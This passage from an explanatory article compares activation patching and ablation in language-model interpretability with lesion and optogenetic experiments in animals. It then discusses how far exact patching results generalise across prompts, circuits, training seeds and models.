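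For the fifth step, the experimenter needs to know which components might be backups. Gong's team ablated each candidate head twice, once with the name movers intact and once without them, and ranked the candidates by how much larger the effect was without the name movers. A known backup ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact network. For GPT-2 small, this takes 284 forward passes per prompt. The method is less dependable elsewhere. In 12 tests on different groups of heads, its scores had an average rank correlation of only 0.12 with the repair measured by freezing, so a high score is a reason to test a head but doesn't prove that it is a backup.

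Ablating the name movers and the known backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. An experimenter should compare this result with joint ablations of randomly chosen heads, because removing many heads at once can do damage for reasons unrelated to backup.

A small drop after a single ablation does not prove that a component has no role. McGrath and colleagues give two cases in which the drop is exactly zero. In one, a component adds 1 to the output and a later one always cancels it, so the output is 0 with or without the first component. In the other, the later component adds 1 only when the first is removed, so the output is always 1. If the experimenter freezes the later component at its value from the intact run and repeats the ablation, the output falls by 1 in both cases. The frozen value is -1 if the later component was cancelling the first, and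 0 if it acts only when the first is missing.

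## How patching compares with lesions and optogenetics in animals

Since the 1820s, neuroscientists have removed parts of animals' brains to learn what those parts do, so they encountered the problems of compensation and unnatural internal states long before anyone ablated an attention head. They also have to work out what would have happened without the treatment, but they can't rerun the same brain from the same state.

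### Removing tissue and switching neurons with light

A *lesion* is permanent damage to a chosen part of the brain. As Bell and Bultitude explain in *Methods matter* (2018), a surgeon can open the skull and suck out the tissue, but this often cuts nerve fibres that only pass through the area. Injecting a toxin that overstimulates neurons until they die spares those fibres, though it is harder to tell how far the toxin has spread. After either operation, the animal needs a few days to a few weeks to recover before testing.

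The usual control for a lesion is *sham surgery*, in which other animals get the same anaesthetic and opening in the skull but keep the tissue. Researchers can also remove a different area for comparison. Neither control accounts for damage that spreads from the lesion, since neurons elsewhere may die when they lose their connections to the missing tissue.

*Optogenetics* makes neurons sensitive to light. Researchers use a virus or selective breeding to give chosen neurons an *opsin*, a light-sensitive protein of a kind found in algae and microbes. Some opsins make a neuron fire when light reaches them, and others silence it. To silence an area, researchers can put a silencing opsin in its excitatory neurons or use light to excite the inhibitory neurons that suppress them.

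Light can affect behaviour even without an opsin. Allen, Singer and Boyden (2015) warn in *Principles of designing interpretable optogenetic behavior experiments* that light can warm the brain by a fraction of a degree or more, and that the animal may see it. Control animals therefore get the same light and a similar protein that doesn't respond to it. The genetic change can also affect behaviour. One line of mice with an opsin in the neurons that release acetylcholine also carried an extra gene for transporting acetylcholine, which altered their behaviour.

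Because light switches on and off within milliseconds, researchers can randomly mix trials with and without it in the same animal, so tiredness, thirst and practice affect both kinds of trial equally. Comparing the two gives the light's average effect in that animal, but not its effect on any one trial.

| | Lesion | Optogenetics | Ablation or patching in a network |
|---|---|---|---|
| What stays the same | The species and the task, but each brain is different | The animal, but not its state from trial to trial | The input, weights, random draws and arithmetic |
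| What value the experimenter writes in | None, because the tissue is gone | More firing or less, and rarely a chosen pattern | Any number, including one from another run |
| Precision in space | An area, sometimes with passing fibres | A type of cell, or a small group of cells | One head, neuron or direction |
| Precision in time | Permanent | Milliseconds | One layer at one token |
| Side effects | Surgery and the death of connected cells | Heat, visible light, the added protein and disturbed neighbours | Unusual internal states |
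| Learning between trials | Yes | Yes | None while the weights stay fixed |

The least obvious difference is in the value that replaces the original activity. Setting an attention head's output to zero removes all of it, whereas optogenetic silencing usually leaves some activity. Slonina, Poole and Bizley (2022) suggest in *What can we learn from inactivation studies?* that other brain areas may respond to the remaining activity as if it were a real signal, even if it no longer carries information about what the animal sees or hears.

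Animals can learn between trials, unlike a network with fixed weights, and this also complicates the choice of reward. If animals earn rewards for correct answers on trials where neurons are silenced, they may learn to solve the task another way. If the rewards on those trials are random, animals that notice the light may change their strategy.

### A skill that survives a lesion but not silencing

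In *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015) found in rats and songbirds that a part of the brain can seem essential when researchers silence it but unnecessary when they destroy it.

The rats earned water by pressing a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart. Each rat developed its own precise sequence of paw movements. The same laboratory had already shown that rats keep this skill after losing their motor cortex, the area of the brain's surface most closely associated with movement. In this experiment, the team injected five trained rats with muscimol, a drug that silences neurons for a few hours. The drug reached a much smaller volume of tissue than the lesions had removed, yet it severely disrupted the rats' timing and paw movements. Injections of salt solution served as the control.

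Scientific American's *Brain Manipulation Studies May Produce Spurious Links to Behavior* reports that the team found the discrepancy by accident. Bence Ölveczky, who led the work, had damaged one rat's motor cortex during an injection and decided to destroy the area. Ten days later, without any practice, the rat pressed the lever correctly. Exciting motor cortex with light also disrupted the skill in five other rats, although the same light produced no visible movement while they rested.

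To find out why, the team studied zebra finches, because researchers have mapped their song circuits in detail. An area called Nif sends excitatory signals to HVC, which is thought to set the timing of the song. The team destroyed Nif on both sides of the brain in five birds, which began singing again two days later with normal songs. When the team instead silenced Nif with muscimol in five others, the birds soon sang, but their songs resembled the babbling of young birds or of adults without HVC. The same dose injected slightly above Nif, closer to HVC, had no effect, so the drug probably hadn't leaked into HVC.

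The lesioned birds hadn't sung on the first day, so they might have had the same problem and recovered before they sang again. To check, the team destroyed Nif on one side with an electric current while recording from HVC. In four of 11 birds, the current destroyed more than 80% of Nif. HVC's activity outside singing dropped sharply, then returned with a time constant of 3.4 hours, so about 63% of the gap closed in that time. The birds resumed singing after about 1.3 hours. Some of their early songs were badly degraded, but the songs were back to normal by the second day. HVC's activity during song took until the third day to return to its old pattern, apart from the normal drift in such recordings.

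The more of Nif the electric current destroyed, the more HVC's activity changed, with correlations of about 0.9 in magnitude across the birds. This suggests that HVC was reacting to the loss of Nif's input rather than to the current itself.

Otchy and colleagues then simulated HVC as a chain of neurons in which each group triggers the next. Without Nif's input, many neurons no longer reached their firing threshold, so the activity slowed or stopped before the end of the chain. The chain worked again after each simulated neuron gradually adjusted its own sensitivity to restore its usual firing rate, a process called *homeostasis*. The real birds' songs had also slowed and ended early after the lesion, then recovered. The team acknowledges that other mechanisms could explain the recovery.

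Otchy and colleagues call an area *permissive* if other areas need its input to work normally but get no essential information from it. An *instructive* area supplies information or computation that the behaviour depends on and no other area provides. Nif seems to be permissive for an established song.

Zero ablation can cause the same confusion in a network, but experimenters can reduce it by replacing the component's output with its average or with its value from a matched prompt. Researchers have no easy way to do this for Nif. HVC adjusts to the loss of Nif within days, but a network's later layers never adjust to a zeroed component because their weights are fixed, so the network remains in a condition like the finch's in its first hours without Nif.

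Disturbing Nif's input to HVC doesn't always disrupt the song. In *Holistic Motor Control of Zebra Finch Song Syllable Sequences*, a 2025 study, Nif's nerve endings in HVC carried an opsin that normally silences neurons. Shining light on these endings changed HVC's activity in anaesthetised birds, but 200-millisecond pulses during singing didn't disrupt the song in any measured way in four birds. This result is compatible with the muscimol result because the pulses were much shorter than muscimol's effect and acted only on Nif's connections to HVC.

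### The same mice under brief, lasting and brief silencing

An animal may recover after a lesion either because the lesioned area was only permissive or because it was instructive and another area took over. Quintana, Bounds and colleagues (2025) designed an experiment to distinguish these possibilities by silencing an area for different lengths of time in the same animals (*Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits*).

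Mice with their heads held still learned to lick a spout when they saw a striped pattern. The team varied the pattern's contrast and calculated each mouse's detection threshold, the contrast at which its rate of correct licks was halfway between its lowest and highest levels. A higher threshold means the mouse is worse at seeing faint patterns.

The team first removed the primary visual cortex, V1, on one side in seven mice. The mice's thresholds rose sharply the next day, then recovered substantially but not completely within seven to ten days. Removing an area that processes touch had a much smaller effect, so surgery alone couldn't explain the loss. But many neurons had died in the part of the thalamus that relays signals from the eyes, which could be why the recovery was incomplete.

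A separate group of 13 mice then went through three stages of optogenetic silencing. The light stayed off between sessions, so V1 worked normally for the rest of the day.

| Stage | When the light was on | Detection of faint patterns with the light on |
|---|---|---|
| Brief silencing, 6 days | About a third of trials | Much worse |
| Lasting silencing, 6 days | The whole session, about an hour | Close to normal |
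| Brief silencing again, 4 days analysed | About a third of trials | Much worse again |

To keep the mice from using the light as a cue, the team started it at a random moment before each pattern, shielded their eyes from it and added a masking light. Stronger light made no measurable difference in four mice without an opsin.

In the third stage, briefly silencing V1 soon made the mice miss faint patterns again. It should have done little harm if the mice had permanently relearned the task without V1. It should also have done little harm if V1 were merely permissive, because an area that depended on it would have had to adjust during the second stage, as HVC did in the finches. That area might have lost its adjustment overnight, while V1 was active, but then the mice should have done badly at the start of every lasting session. They did about as well as at the end of the previous one.

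Quintana and colleagues conclude that V1 is the default source of information for this task. When V1 is unavailable for long enough, the mice switch to another source, and they switch back when V1 is available again.

The experiment supports this explanation better than the alternatives, but two details weaken that support. The paper gives conflicting p-values for the first full day of lasting silencing. According to the text, the mice had already recovered substantially by then, but the figure's legend implies that they hadn't. Recovery by the sixth day is clear from both. The silencing was also incomplete. In recordings from three mice, brief silencing cut V1's response to the strongest pattern by 83%, and lasting silencing cut it by 76%. Some mice may have learned to use the remaining quarter of V1's activity, though mice also partly recovered after lesions that left much less of V1.

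An animal can adapt after a lesion, but an ablated network gives the same result on the hundredth run as on the first, so the experimenter doesn't need to test it in stages to separate the immediate effect from later adaptation.

### Light that reaches the wrong cells

Ordinary optogenetics shines light on a whole region, so many neurons respond at once. In *Inferring causal connectivity from pairwise recordings and optogenetics*, Lepperød, Stöber and colleagues (2023) simulate three neurons, A, B and C, to show how this can mislead researchers. The light activates A and B, but only B connects to C. Because A and B fire together, A's firing also predicts C's, and a standard correlation method finds a connection from A to C that doesn't exist.

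They suggest using a natural accident to separate the two. A neuron that has just fired can't fire again for a moment, so it misses some pulses more or less at random. The effect of B on C is then approximately

effect = (C's firing rate when B can respond - C's rate when it can't) / (B's rate when it can respond - B's rate when it can't)

Suppose B fires on 60% of the pulses to which it can respond and on none of the others, while C fires on 20% of the first group and 8% of the second. Dividing the difference in C's rate by the difference in B's gives 0.12/0.60 = 0.2, so a spike in B raises C's chance of firing by 20 percentage points. C's rate would be the same whether or not A could respond, so A's effect would be zero. The state of the whole brain can still influence both when B last fired and whether C fires, so the team also subtracts a baseline. The method performed better than simpler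 ones in simulated networks, where the true connections were known.

Researchers can also target individual neurons with *two-photon holographic optogenetics*, which shapes a laser beam into many small spots, one for each chosen neuron. An opsin responds strongly only where the light is concentrated, but the spots are not perfectly confined. In *Probing inter-areal computations with a two-photon holographic mesoscope*, Abdeladim, Jagadisan and colleagues (2026) measured the trade-off in living mice, using a system that can reach several areas of the brain's surface. The last column gives the depth range over which a spot produced at least half of its maximum effect on a neuron.

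| Laser power | Targeted cells that responded | Depth range |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 mW | 29% | 35 micrometres |
| 1 mW | 82% | 46 micrometres |
| 2 mW | 98% | 60 micrometres |
| 4 mW | 100% | 66 micrometres |
| 8 mW | 100% | 70 micrometres |

The body of a neuron is about 15 micrometres across. At the lowest light power, the experimenter misses most of the target neurons, and at higher power the light is more likely to activate their neighbours as well. Triplett, Bäumler and colleagues (2025), in *Fast photostimulus optimization for holographic control of neural ensemble activity in vivo*, reduce this problem by measuring how each neuron responds to light aimed near it, then calculating where to place the spots. In an artificial network, an experimenter can overwrite neuron 512 without changing neuron 513, at least until a later layer uses the new value.

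### Writing in natural patterns

Even perfectly aimed light can create activity that the brain never produces by itself, such as a whole population of neurons firing at the same instant. Neurons can also fire a burst when silencing ends, so an experiment meant to silence an area may briefly activate it.

Shenoy and Kao (2021) describe the problem geometrically in *Measurement, manipulation and modeling of brain-wide neural population dynamics*. A recording of 100 neurons gives 100 numbers at each moment, but the neurons' activity is correlated, so a few combinations of those numbers capture most of the variation. These combinations define a *manifold*, a lower-dimensional space within the 100-dimensional one. Stimulation that ignores the manifold generally pushes activity outside it, into the equivalent of an off-distribution state in a neural network. To keep activity within it, researchers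 would generally have to excite some neurons and inhibit others with millisecond precision. According to *Technical development of two-photon optogenetic stimulation and its potential application*, a 2026 review, the devices that form the spots of light used for stimulation typically need tens of milliseconds to change pattern, though the fastest take close to one millisecond.

The closest analogue of patching is to record a natural pattern of neural activity, then write part of it back in. Shin, Ogando and colleagues did this in *Recurrent pattern completion drives the neocortical representation of sensory inference* (2025), using a visual illusion in which shapes arranged around a gap make a bar appear to cross it.

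The team first recorded several thousand neurons in V1 while mice saw four images. Two contained an illusory bar, and the other two rearranged the same shapes so that the bar disappeared. About 4% of the neurons responded to one of the illusory bars but to neither rearranged image. The team then activated about 18 of these neurons at a time while the screen showed no image. A program trained to identify the four images from V1's activity classified the resulting activity, using only neurons more than 50 micrometres from any target. It picked the matching image 40% of the time, compared with 48% for activity evoked by real images and 25% by chance. Activating a similar number of neurons that respond to the separate shapes gave results no better than chance.

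This is good evidence that a few neurons can complete a larger pattern, but it doesn't show that the mice saw a bar. The team also controlled only the activity of a small group, not the precise firing of each cell. Copying a layer's full residual stream, in contrast, transfers every number exactly.

Reproducing a pattern's effects is harder in other brain areas than in the area being stimulated. Abdeladim and colleagues activated V1 neurons that prefer stripes at the same angle. A program trained on real images then identified the angle 32% of the time from all the recorded neurons and 27% of the time from areas outside V1, compared with 25% by chance. Both results were statistically significant, but the second was barely above chance.

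Stimulation may also fail to impose the intended pattern on the brain. In *Optogenetic stimulation of memory-tagged neurons elicits endogenous patterns of neural activity*, Jou, Hurtado and colleagues (2025) studied *engram* experiments, in which researchers label neurons that are active during a memory and later switch them on with light. Their mice learned to avoid the part of an arena where they received shocks. A drug given before a session caused neurons that were strongly active during the session to start making an opsin. Two weeks later, the team put the mice in a similar arena where they had never received shocks and switched on the light. The seven mice labelled during the avoidance task avoided the place where the shock zone would have been. Six mice labelled in the harmless arena did not, nor did four that had the fluorescent label without the opsin.

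Recordings from the hippocampus, a region important for memory and navigation, don't support the simple explanation that the light recreated the memory's firing pattern. In anaesthetised mice, 45% of cells followed the rhythm of the light, although only 15% were labelled. In awake mice running on a track, the light raised the firing of 22% of labelled cells and 19% of unlabelled cells. Cells that normally fire at a particular place on the track continued to do so. Pairs of cells that tended to fire together before the light also tended to do so during it, with a correlation of 0.48.

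Jou and colleagues conclude that the stimulation prompted the network to produce one of its own stored patterns. The recordings came from mice running on a track or with their heads held still, not from mice showing the avoidance, so the link between the two results is indirect. Still, the study shows that a pattern written into a brain may not persist. In an artificial neural network, an overwritten activation keeps its new value, and the experimenter can read exactly how every later component responds.

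### Recovery over days and compensation within one pass

Animals can recover from the loss of an area by several routes. Neurons may adjust their sensitivity, the animal may relearn the task, or another area may take over. The times vary widely:

| Intervention | Time until performance returned |
|---|---|
| Destroying Nif in finches | One to two days |
| Removing V1 in mice | Partly, within seven to ten days |
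| Silencing V1 throughout each session | Between one and six days |
| Silencing inhibitory neurons in HVC | Several weeks |
| Ablating an attention head | The same forward pass, if at all |

The result for inhibitory neurons comes from *Resilience of A Learned Motor Behavior After Chronic Disruption of Inhibitory Circuits*. The finches in that study recovered their songs even without lMAN, an area usually critical for learning to sing, which suggests that they didn't simply relearn them in the usual way.

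Experimenters can separate learning from other kinds of recovery by preventing practice. Otchy's rats performed correctly in their first session after surgery, so they can't have relearned the task in the meantime. Preventing practice is much harder for seeing or walking, which animals practise all day. Quintana and colleagues cite a study in which mice that had lost part of the cortex for touch recovered within about two days, but only with experience of the task.

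Recovery can also begin during brief silencing. Allen and colleagues describe an experiment on fear memories in which silencing part of the hippocampus for 30 minutes led the brain to use another area instead, but silencing it for less time did not.

Self-repair in a network involves none of these processes, and nothing carries over to the next run. Permanently deleting a component and then continuing training, which changes the weights, would be a better analogue of recovery from a lesion.

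In both fields, removing one component can make it look less important than it is if another can make up for its loss, as with the name movers and their backups. Bell and Bultitude describe two brain areas involved in eye movements that can each make up for the loss of the other. They also describe a human case in which the kind of intervention reversed the effect. Permanent damage to the frontal eye fields made people worse at holding back eye movements, while temporarily disrupting the same area with magnetic pulses made them better at it.

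### How close biology comes to a rerun

Biologists have developed several substitutes for running the same case twice. The most common is the *inbred strain*, a line of animals mated with close relatives for so many generations that its members are almost genetically identical. Quintana's 13 mice came from one such strain, C57BL/6J. But genes don't determine every connection in a brain or everything that happens to an animal. Even among these mice, the team had to choose a different set of contrasts for some to measure their thresholds reliably. Two inbred mice are more like two networks trained from the same code with different random draws than like two copies of one trained network.

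Experiments on bacteria come closer to exact reruns because researchers can freeze bacteria alive. In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski started 12 populations of *E. coli* from a single strain, and researchers have frozen samples every 500 generations since. After about 31,500 generations, one population had evolved the ability to feed on citrate in the presence of oxygen, which *E. coli* normally can't do. Zachary Blount, working with Lenski, thawed earlier samples and let them evolve again many times. The ability reappeared in a few of these replays, but only in those that started from about generation 20,000 or later, apparently because some earlier change had made the ability more likely to evolve.

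Replaying evolution from a frozen sample is similar to generating many continuations from a shared opening text. Each replay has the same starting point but different random mutations. Researchers can estimate how often citrate use evolves from a given generation, but they can't repeat the original history with one mutation removed. Mice can't be frozen and revived, so even these replays aren't possible with them.

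A third substitute is to run the experiment on a computer model. Researchers record many neurons and train a network to reproduce their activity, which gives them a *digital twin* that they can rerun exactly. Otchy's team built their simulation of HVC from general knowledge of the area, but it similarly let them run the same chain of neurons with and without Nif.

The comparison is exact only for the model. Shenoy and Kao describe a "realism gap" between such networks and real neural circuits. The models usually calculate average firing rates instead of individual spikes, and their connections have fixed strengths, while those in the brain keep changing. Important inputs may also come from areas that nobody recorded. A model can match every recording and still respond to an intervention differently from the brain, so researchers have to test its predictions by performing the same intervention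 in an animal.

### Where animal experiments have the advantage

Neuroscientists often know more about the parts they change than researchers who patch neural networks do. They can identify a type of neuron by its genes, shape and connections, then target the same type in another animal. Otchy's team located Nif with a dye that travelled back along its connections from HVC, without relying on the birds' behaviour. A name mover, in contrast, is a head defined by copying names in a particular kind of sentence, and the same head may do something else in other text. Slonina and colleagues point out, however, that silencing an area through different kinds of inhibitory neuron may affect behaviour differently, and that targeting by cell type works mostly in mice.

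The outcome of an animal experiment is also closer to what researchers want to explain. A finch has to coordinate its breathing and muscles to sing, and a mouse that avoids a shock zone has to find its way around a real place. A logit difference measures how much higher a model scores one word than another in a prompt the experimenter chose. Language models can act as agents in richer settings, but those runs are much harder to repeat exactly.

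Researchers can also intervene in a brain with cuts, cooling, drugs or light. These methods have different side effects, so agreement between them is stronger evidence than repeated use of one. Disagreement can also be informative. Researchers discovered the recovery of HVC because lesions and muscimol gave opposite results. Ablation, patching and steering are less independent of one another, because they all replace numbers in the same forward pass and can put the network in a state it wouldn't otherwise reach.

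Animals learn during an experiment, so researchers can study learning itself. Ölveczky's laboratory found that rats need motor cortex to acquire a lever-pressing skill but not to perform it afterward. Ablating a component of a trained network can't show whether the network needed that component to learn. Researchers would have to remove the component before or during training and train the network again. They would then be comparing two different networks, much as a lesion study compares two groups of rats.

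## From one exact comparison to a general claim

Rerunning a trained network on the same prompt does not produce a new case to study, although training the network again does. Exact reruns remove the noise within a case but do not reduce the differences between cases. How far a result generalises therefore depends on how many different prompts, tasks and networks the experimenter has tried.

### Four effects measured without error

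Suppose an experimenter patches the same head on four prompts, and the logit difference changes by +3, +2, 0 and -1. Every run repeats bit for bit, so the four changes and their average of 1 are exact.

The average over all prompts of this kind is much less certain. The four effects average 1, although none of them equals 1, and their standard deviation is 1.83. The standard error of their average is therefore 1.83/√4 = 0.91. If the experimenter picked the prompts at random, the usual 95% confidence interval for such a small sample runs from -1.9 to 3.9, so the patch might even lower the logit difference on average.

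Running each prompt 100 times would give 400 numbers. Treating them as 400 independent results would give a standard error of 0.08 and an interval from 0.84 to 1.16. Biologists call this mistake *pseudoreplication*. The extra runs can only repeat the first ones, so the experiment still has four cases.

With n prompts and m runs of each, the variance of the average is

(variance between prompts + noise variance/m) / n

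Exact reruns set the noise variance to zero. If the noise had a standard deviation of 0.1, removing it would lower the standard error in this example from 0.914 to 0.913. Narrowing the interval to about 0.5 on either side would take roughly 50 prompts.

Because the reruns are exact, the experimenter knows that the patch's effect really differs across the four prompts and can look for a reason. Perhaps the correct name comes first in the two prompts with positive effects. New prompts that vary only the order of the names would test that idea.

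### What counts as a new case

| The claim is about | What the experimenter has to vary | One case is |
|---|---|---|
| Other prompts of the same form | Names, places and objects | A prompt |
| Other wordings | The sentence around them | A template |
| Other tasks | What the model has to work out | A task |
| Other training runs | The random seed used in training | A trained network |
| Other models | The design, size and training data | A kind of model |

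A thousand prompts tested on one network count as a thousand cases in the first row but only one in the fourth. If the prompts all come from one template, they also count as only one case in the second row.

*Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) notes that several mechanisms can perform the same function, so a causal link that holds for one set of inputs or one model may not hold for another.

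### Circuits found from different samples of prompts

Programs that search for circuits usually score *edges*, the connections through which one component's output reaches a later component. They average each edge's score over a set of prompts and keep the highest-scoring edges. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) studied how much the resulting circuit depends on the prompts.

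In exact patching experiments on GPT-2 small, an edge's effect varied between prompts, with a standard deviation that was often about half the average effect. The standard deviation often exceeded the average when the effects were estimated from gradients, as in attribution patching.

The team then ran complete searches with gradient-based methods on GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. To imitate drawing a different sample, they used the *bootstrap*, which builds new datasets by picking prompts at random from the original one, allowing repeats. They compared circuits by the *Jaccard index*, the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. Two circuits of 20 edges with 12 in common have an index of 12/28, or 0.43. The table also gives the circuit error, how often the circuit alone gives a different answer from the full model.

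| What changed between searches | Average Jaccard index | Edges in common, for circuits of equal size | Circuit error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap sample of the prompts | 0.561 | 72% | 44% |
| New datasets of the same general kind | 0.790 | 88% | 30% |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 89% | 15% |

Méloux and colleagues conclude that the general mechanism is fairly robust to rewording, but that individual edges vary with the sample. The rows aren't fully comparable, because the team didn't paraphrase the subject-verb agreement prompts and circuits for that task had a high error in at least one of the Llama models. Oddly, new datasets also changed the circuits less than bootstrap samples did, though a new sample of the same size should change an average about as much as a bootstrap sample does.

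The search settings mattered even more. The team tried seven configurations on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, using a task in which the model completes a range of years. Six of the seven circuits had an error of 19% or 20%, so they were about equally good by that measure. But one of those six had 10 edges and another had 28, and the two shared only three edges (an index of 0.086).

Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average index is above 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap samples. They acknowledge that the index counts every edge equally, so changes in minor edges could lower it even when the circuit's core is stable. They also tested only one family of search methods, but any method that averages varying scores and then applies a cutoff can turn small changes in the scores into different circuits.

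### One circuit, several faithfulness scores

Even a fixed circuit can get different scores. *Faithfulness* measures how well a circuit reproduces the full model's behaviour. In a common version, researchers ablate everything outside the circuit and divide the remaining logit difference by the original one. If the difference falls from 3.5 to 2.8, the circuit's faithfulness is 80%.

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, list six choices behind such a number:

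- how finely to divide the network, for example into layers, heads or neurons
- whether to ablate whole components, single edges or complete paths
- what value to put in
- whether to ablate at every token or only some
- whether to start from the clean or the corrupted prompt
- whether to change the circuit or everything outside it

A comparison of seven earlier studies found that no two had made the same choices about how to intervene. For example, Wang's team tested the indirect-object circuit by replacing the outputs of whole heads with averages at particular tokens, while Arthur Conmy and colleagues replaced the values on single edges with values from corrupted prompts at every token.

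When Miller and colleagues varied these choices on published circuits, small and reasonable-looking changes often altered the scores considerably, partly because the tests measure different things. One test starts from a corrupted prompt and restores the circuit's clean outputs, so some of the clean signal can travel through edges outside the circuit. Another starts from a clean prompt and corrupts every edge outside the circuit, so the signal can travel only through the circuit. We therefore can't use a score of 80% from one test to confirm or contradict a score of 60% from the other, even when both runs repeat exactly.

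### The same model trained from ten seeds

Most patching studies examine one trained copy of each model. Training starts from random weights and presents the data in a random order, so a different seed produces a different network. van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025, *PolyPythias*) made it possible to study this variation by training nine new versions of each of five Pythia models, from 14 million to 410 million weights, which makes ten versions of each size with the originals.

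Average accuracy hardly depended on the seed. Only two of the 50 runs were outliers, both at the largest size and with sudden jumps in their training error. Simple classifiers that predicted parts of speech, sentiment and other properties from the networks' activations also improved at much the same points in training in every version.

The individual answers varied much more. The team measured agreement between versions with Cohen's kappa:

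kappa = (observed agreement - chance agreement) / (1 - chance agreement)

Kappa was about 0.5 at the end of training. If two versions would agree on 25% of questions by chance, a kappa of 0.5 means they agree on 62.5%. Two networks can therefore have the same accuracy while getting different questions right.

This matters for patching, because the effect on a particular prompt may belong to one version of the model. Component names don't carry over between versions either. The heads in a layer start out interchangeable, so nothing in training makes head 9 in one version do the same job as head 9 in another. To make a claim about several seeds, a researcher has to define heads by what they do, such as copying a name, and then find them again in each network. van der Wal and colleagues didn't compare circuits head by head, and their largest model is small by current standards, so their results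 can't show how well such claims would generalize across seeds.

### How far a training run repeats

Fixing the seed doesn't guarantee the same network, because rounding can differ at every training step. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) describes an attempt to reproduce a published model with 150 million weights from its original seed and settings. The new model's average benchmark score differed from the published one's by 1.3 pooled standard deviations. Two runs by the same team differed from each other by about as much, which suggests rerunning was enough to cause the gap.

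Exact repetition is possible with more control. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that one team reproduced seven models exactly by recording and replaying the random choices made in training and by replacing operations whose results varied. It adds that this generally works only on one type of hardware with one version of the software. Exact repetition is no longer limited to small models. According to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026), DeepSeek made the whole training system for its V4 model deterministic and batch-invariant.

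A repeatable training run allows a matched intervention on training itself. A developer could repeat the run without one document, keep everything else the same and attribute every difference between the two networks to that document. But this would show the document's effect for only one seed. To learn its usual effect, the developer would need pairs of runs from many seeds, just as the experimenter with four prompts needs more prompts.

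### What is random when the network is not

Asiaee's *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (July 2026) explains why confidence intervals can apply to a program that makes no random draws. The only randomness comes from the experimenter drawing inputs and interventions from a larger population, and the quantity to estimate is the average score over that population.

For scores between 0 and 1, a standard interval for a sample of n is

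average ± √(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

where δ is the accepted risk of error. With δ = 0.05 and 2,000 prompts, this gives a margin of 0.030. The formula is valid only if the experimenter chose n in advance. In practice, researchers often check the results as they arrive and stop once the evidence looks good enough, which gives chance many opportunities to mislead them.

Asiaee uses *confidence sequences* instead. A 95% confidence sequence gives an interval after every new result, and with a probability of at least 95% all of these intervals contain the true average. The experimenter can therefore look at the results at any time and stop for any reason. A simple way to build a confidence sequence is to divide the 5% risk among all possible sample sizes, giving each n a share proportional to 1/n². This makes the intervals wider, with a margin of 0.070 after 2,000 prompts.

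A second construction uses imaginary bets. For every possible value m of the true average, a gambler starts with a capital of 1 and bets that m is wrong. Each new score multiplies the capital by

1 + λ(score - m)

where the gambler sets the stake λ, between -0.5 and 0.5, before seeing the score. If m is the true average, the game is fair, and the chance that the capital ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. Whenever a gambler reaches 20, the experimenter rules out that value of m. Suppose every score is 0.97 and one gambler bets against an average of 0.90 with λ = 0.5. The capital grows by 3.5% per prompt and passes 20 after 88 prompts. Scores that vary little make steady winnings possible, so this method needs far fewer prompts when results are consistent.

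Asiaee tested both constructions on circuits for the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small. A circuit's score was the fraction of the logit difference recovered by restoring its clean outputs. A circuit of 13 heads averaged 0.972. The betting method needed 102 pairs of prompts to establish that the true average was at least 0.90, compared with 1,875 for the simpler method. At 2,000 pairs, the betting method's margin was about 0.005.

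Which interventions are tested matters as much as how many prompts are used. In another experiment, Asiaee simplified a network that recognises handwritten digits by keeping 256 of the 512 units in one layer. Asiaee then compared the two networks by replacing some of those units' values with values from another image. When each value had a 10% chance of being replaced, the simplified network gave the same answer as the original 99% of the time. At 50%, the figure fell to 69%, so neither result means much without the replacement rate.

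Researchers can search for failures without biasing the average if they weight the results. If a type of intervention makes up 10% of the population but 40% of the tests, each of those tests gets a weight of one quarter. But in Asiaee's comparisons, such searches typically needed more tests than random sampling to settle a question. Someone who scans all 144 heads and reports the best one also has to allow for 144 chances of a lucky result, for example by dividing the accepted 5% risk of a false positive by 144.

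These guarantees cover only the average of the chosen score. The method needs scores between 0 and 1, so Asiaee counts any patch that makes the answer worse as 0. A head that helps on most prompts but does harm on a few would therefore appear more helpful than it is. Asiaee also acknowledges that the interval can't show whether the score measures the right thing.

### The transistors that seemed to belong to one game

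An older experiment shows how exact results can support a wrong general claim. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) applied the methods of neuroscience to the MOS 6502, a chip that engineers already understood completely. The chip ran the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, an early Atari games console. Enthusiasts had photographed it under a microscope and worked out how all its 3,510 main transistors connect. The resulting simulation was deterministic and gave the state of every transistor and wire at every moment.

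The "behaviours" were three video games: Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Jonas and Kording forced one transistor at a time permanently on and checked whether the chip could still draw a game's first frame.

| Games that failed to start | Transistors |
|---|---|
| All three | 1,560 |
| Two | 200 |
| One | 186 |
| None | 1,565 |

(The published counts add up to one more than 3,510.)

Of the transistors that mattered for any game, about one in ten seemed to matter for only one. These transistors carry out simple operations, such as parts of an addition, that any program can use. Jonas and Kording therefore call the finding "grossly misleading", since a naive reader might call them Donkey Kong transistors or Space Invaders transistors.

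A general-purpose part could easily look specialised. Suppose a transistor matters only when a sum carries into the highest digit, and Donkey Kong is the only one of the three games that computes such a sum before its first frame. Breaking the transistor would then stop only Donkey Kong, every time, but it would also stop a fourth game that computed a similar sum. The experiment produced exact results for thousands of transistors, but it tested them on only three games.

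The *double dissociation*, a standard safeguard in neuroscience, would not have helped. In a double dissociation, damage to part A impairs function X but not Y, and damage to part B impairs Y but not X. Researchers regard this as strong evidence that the two functions are separate. One transistor that stops only Donkey Kong and another that stops only Space Invaders would meet that test.

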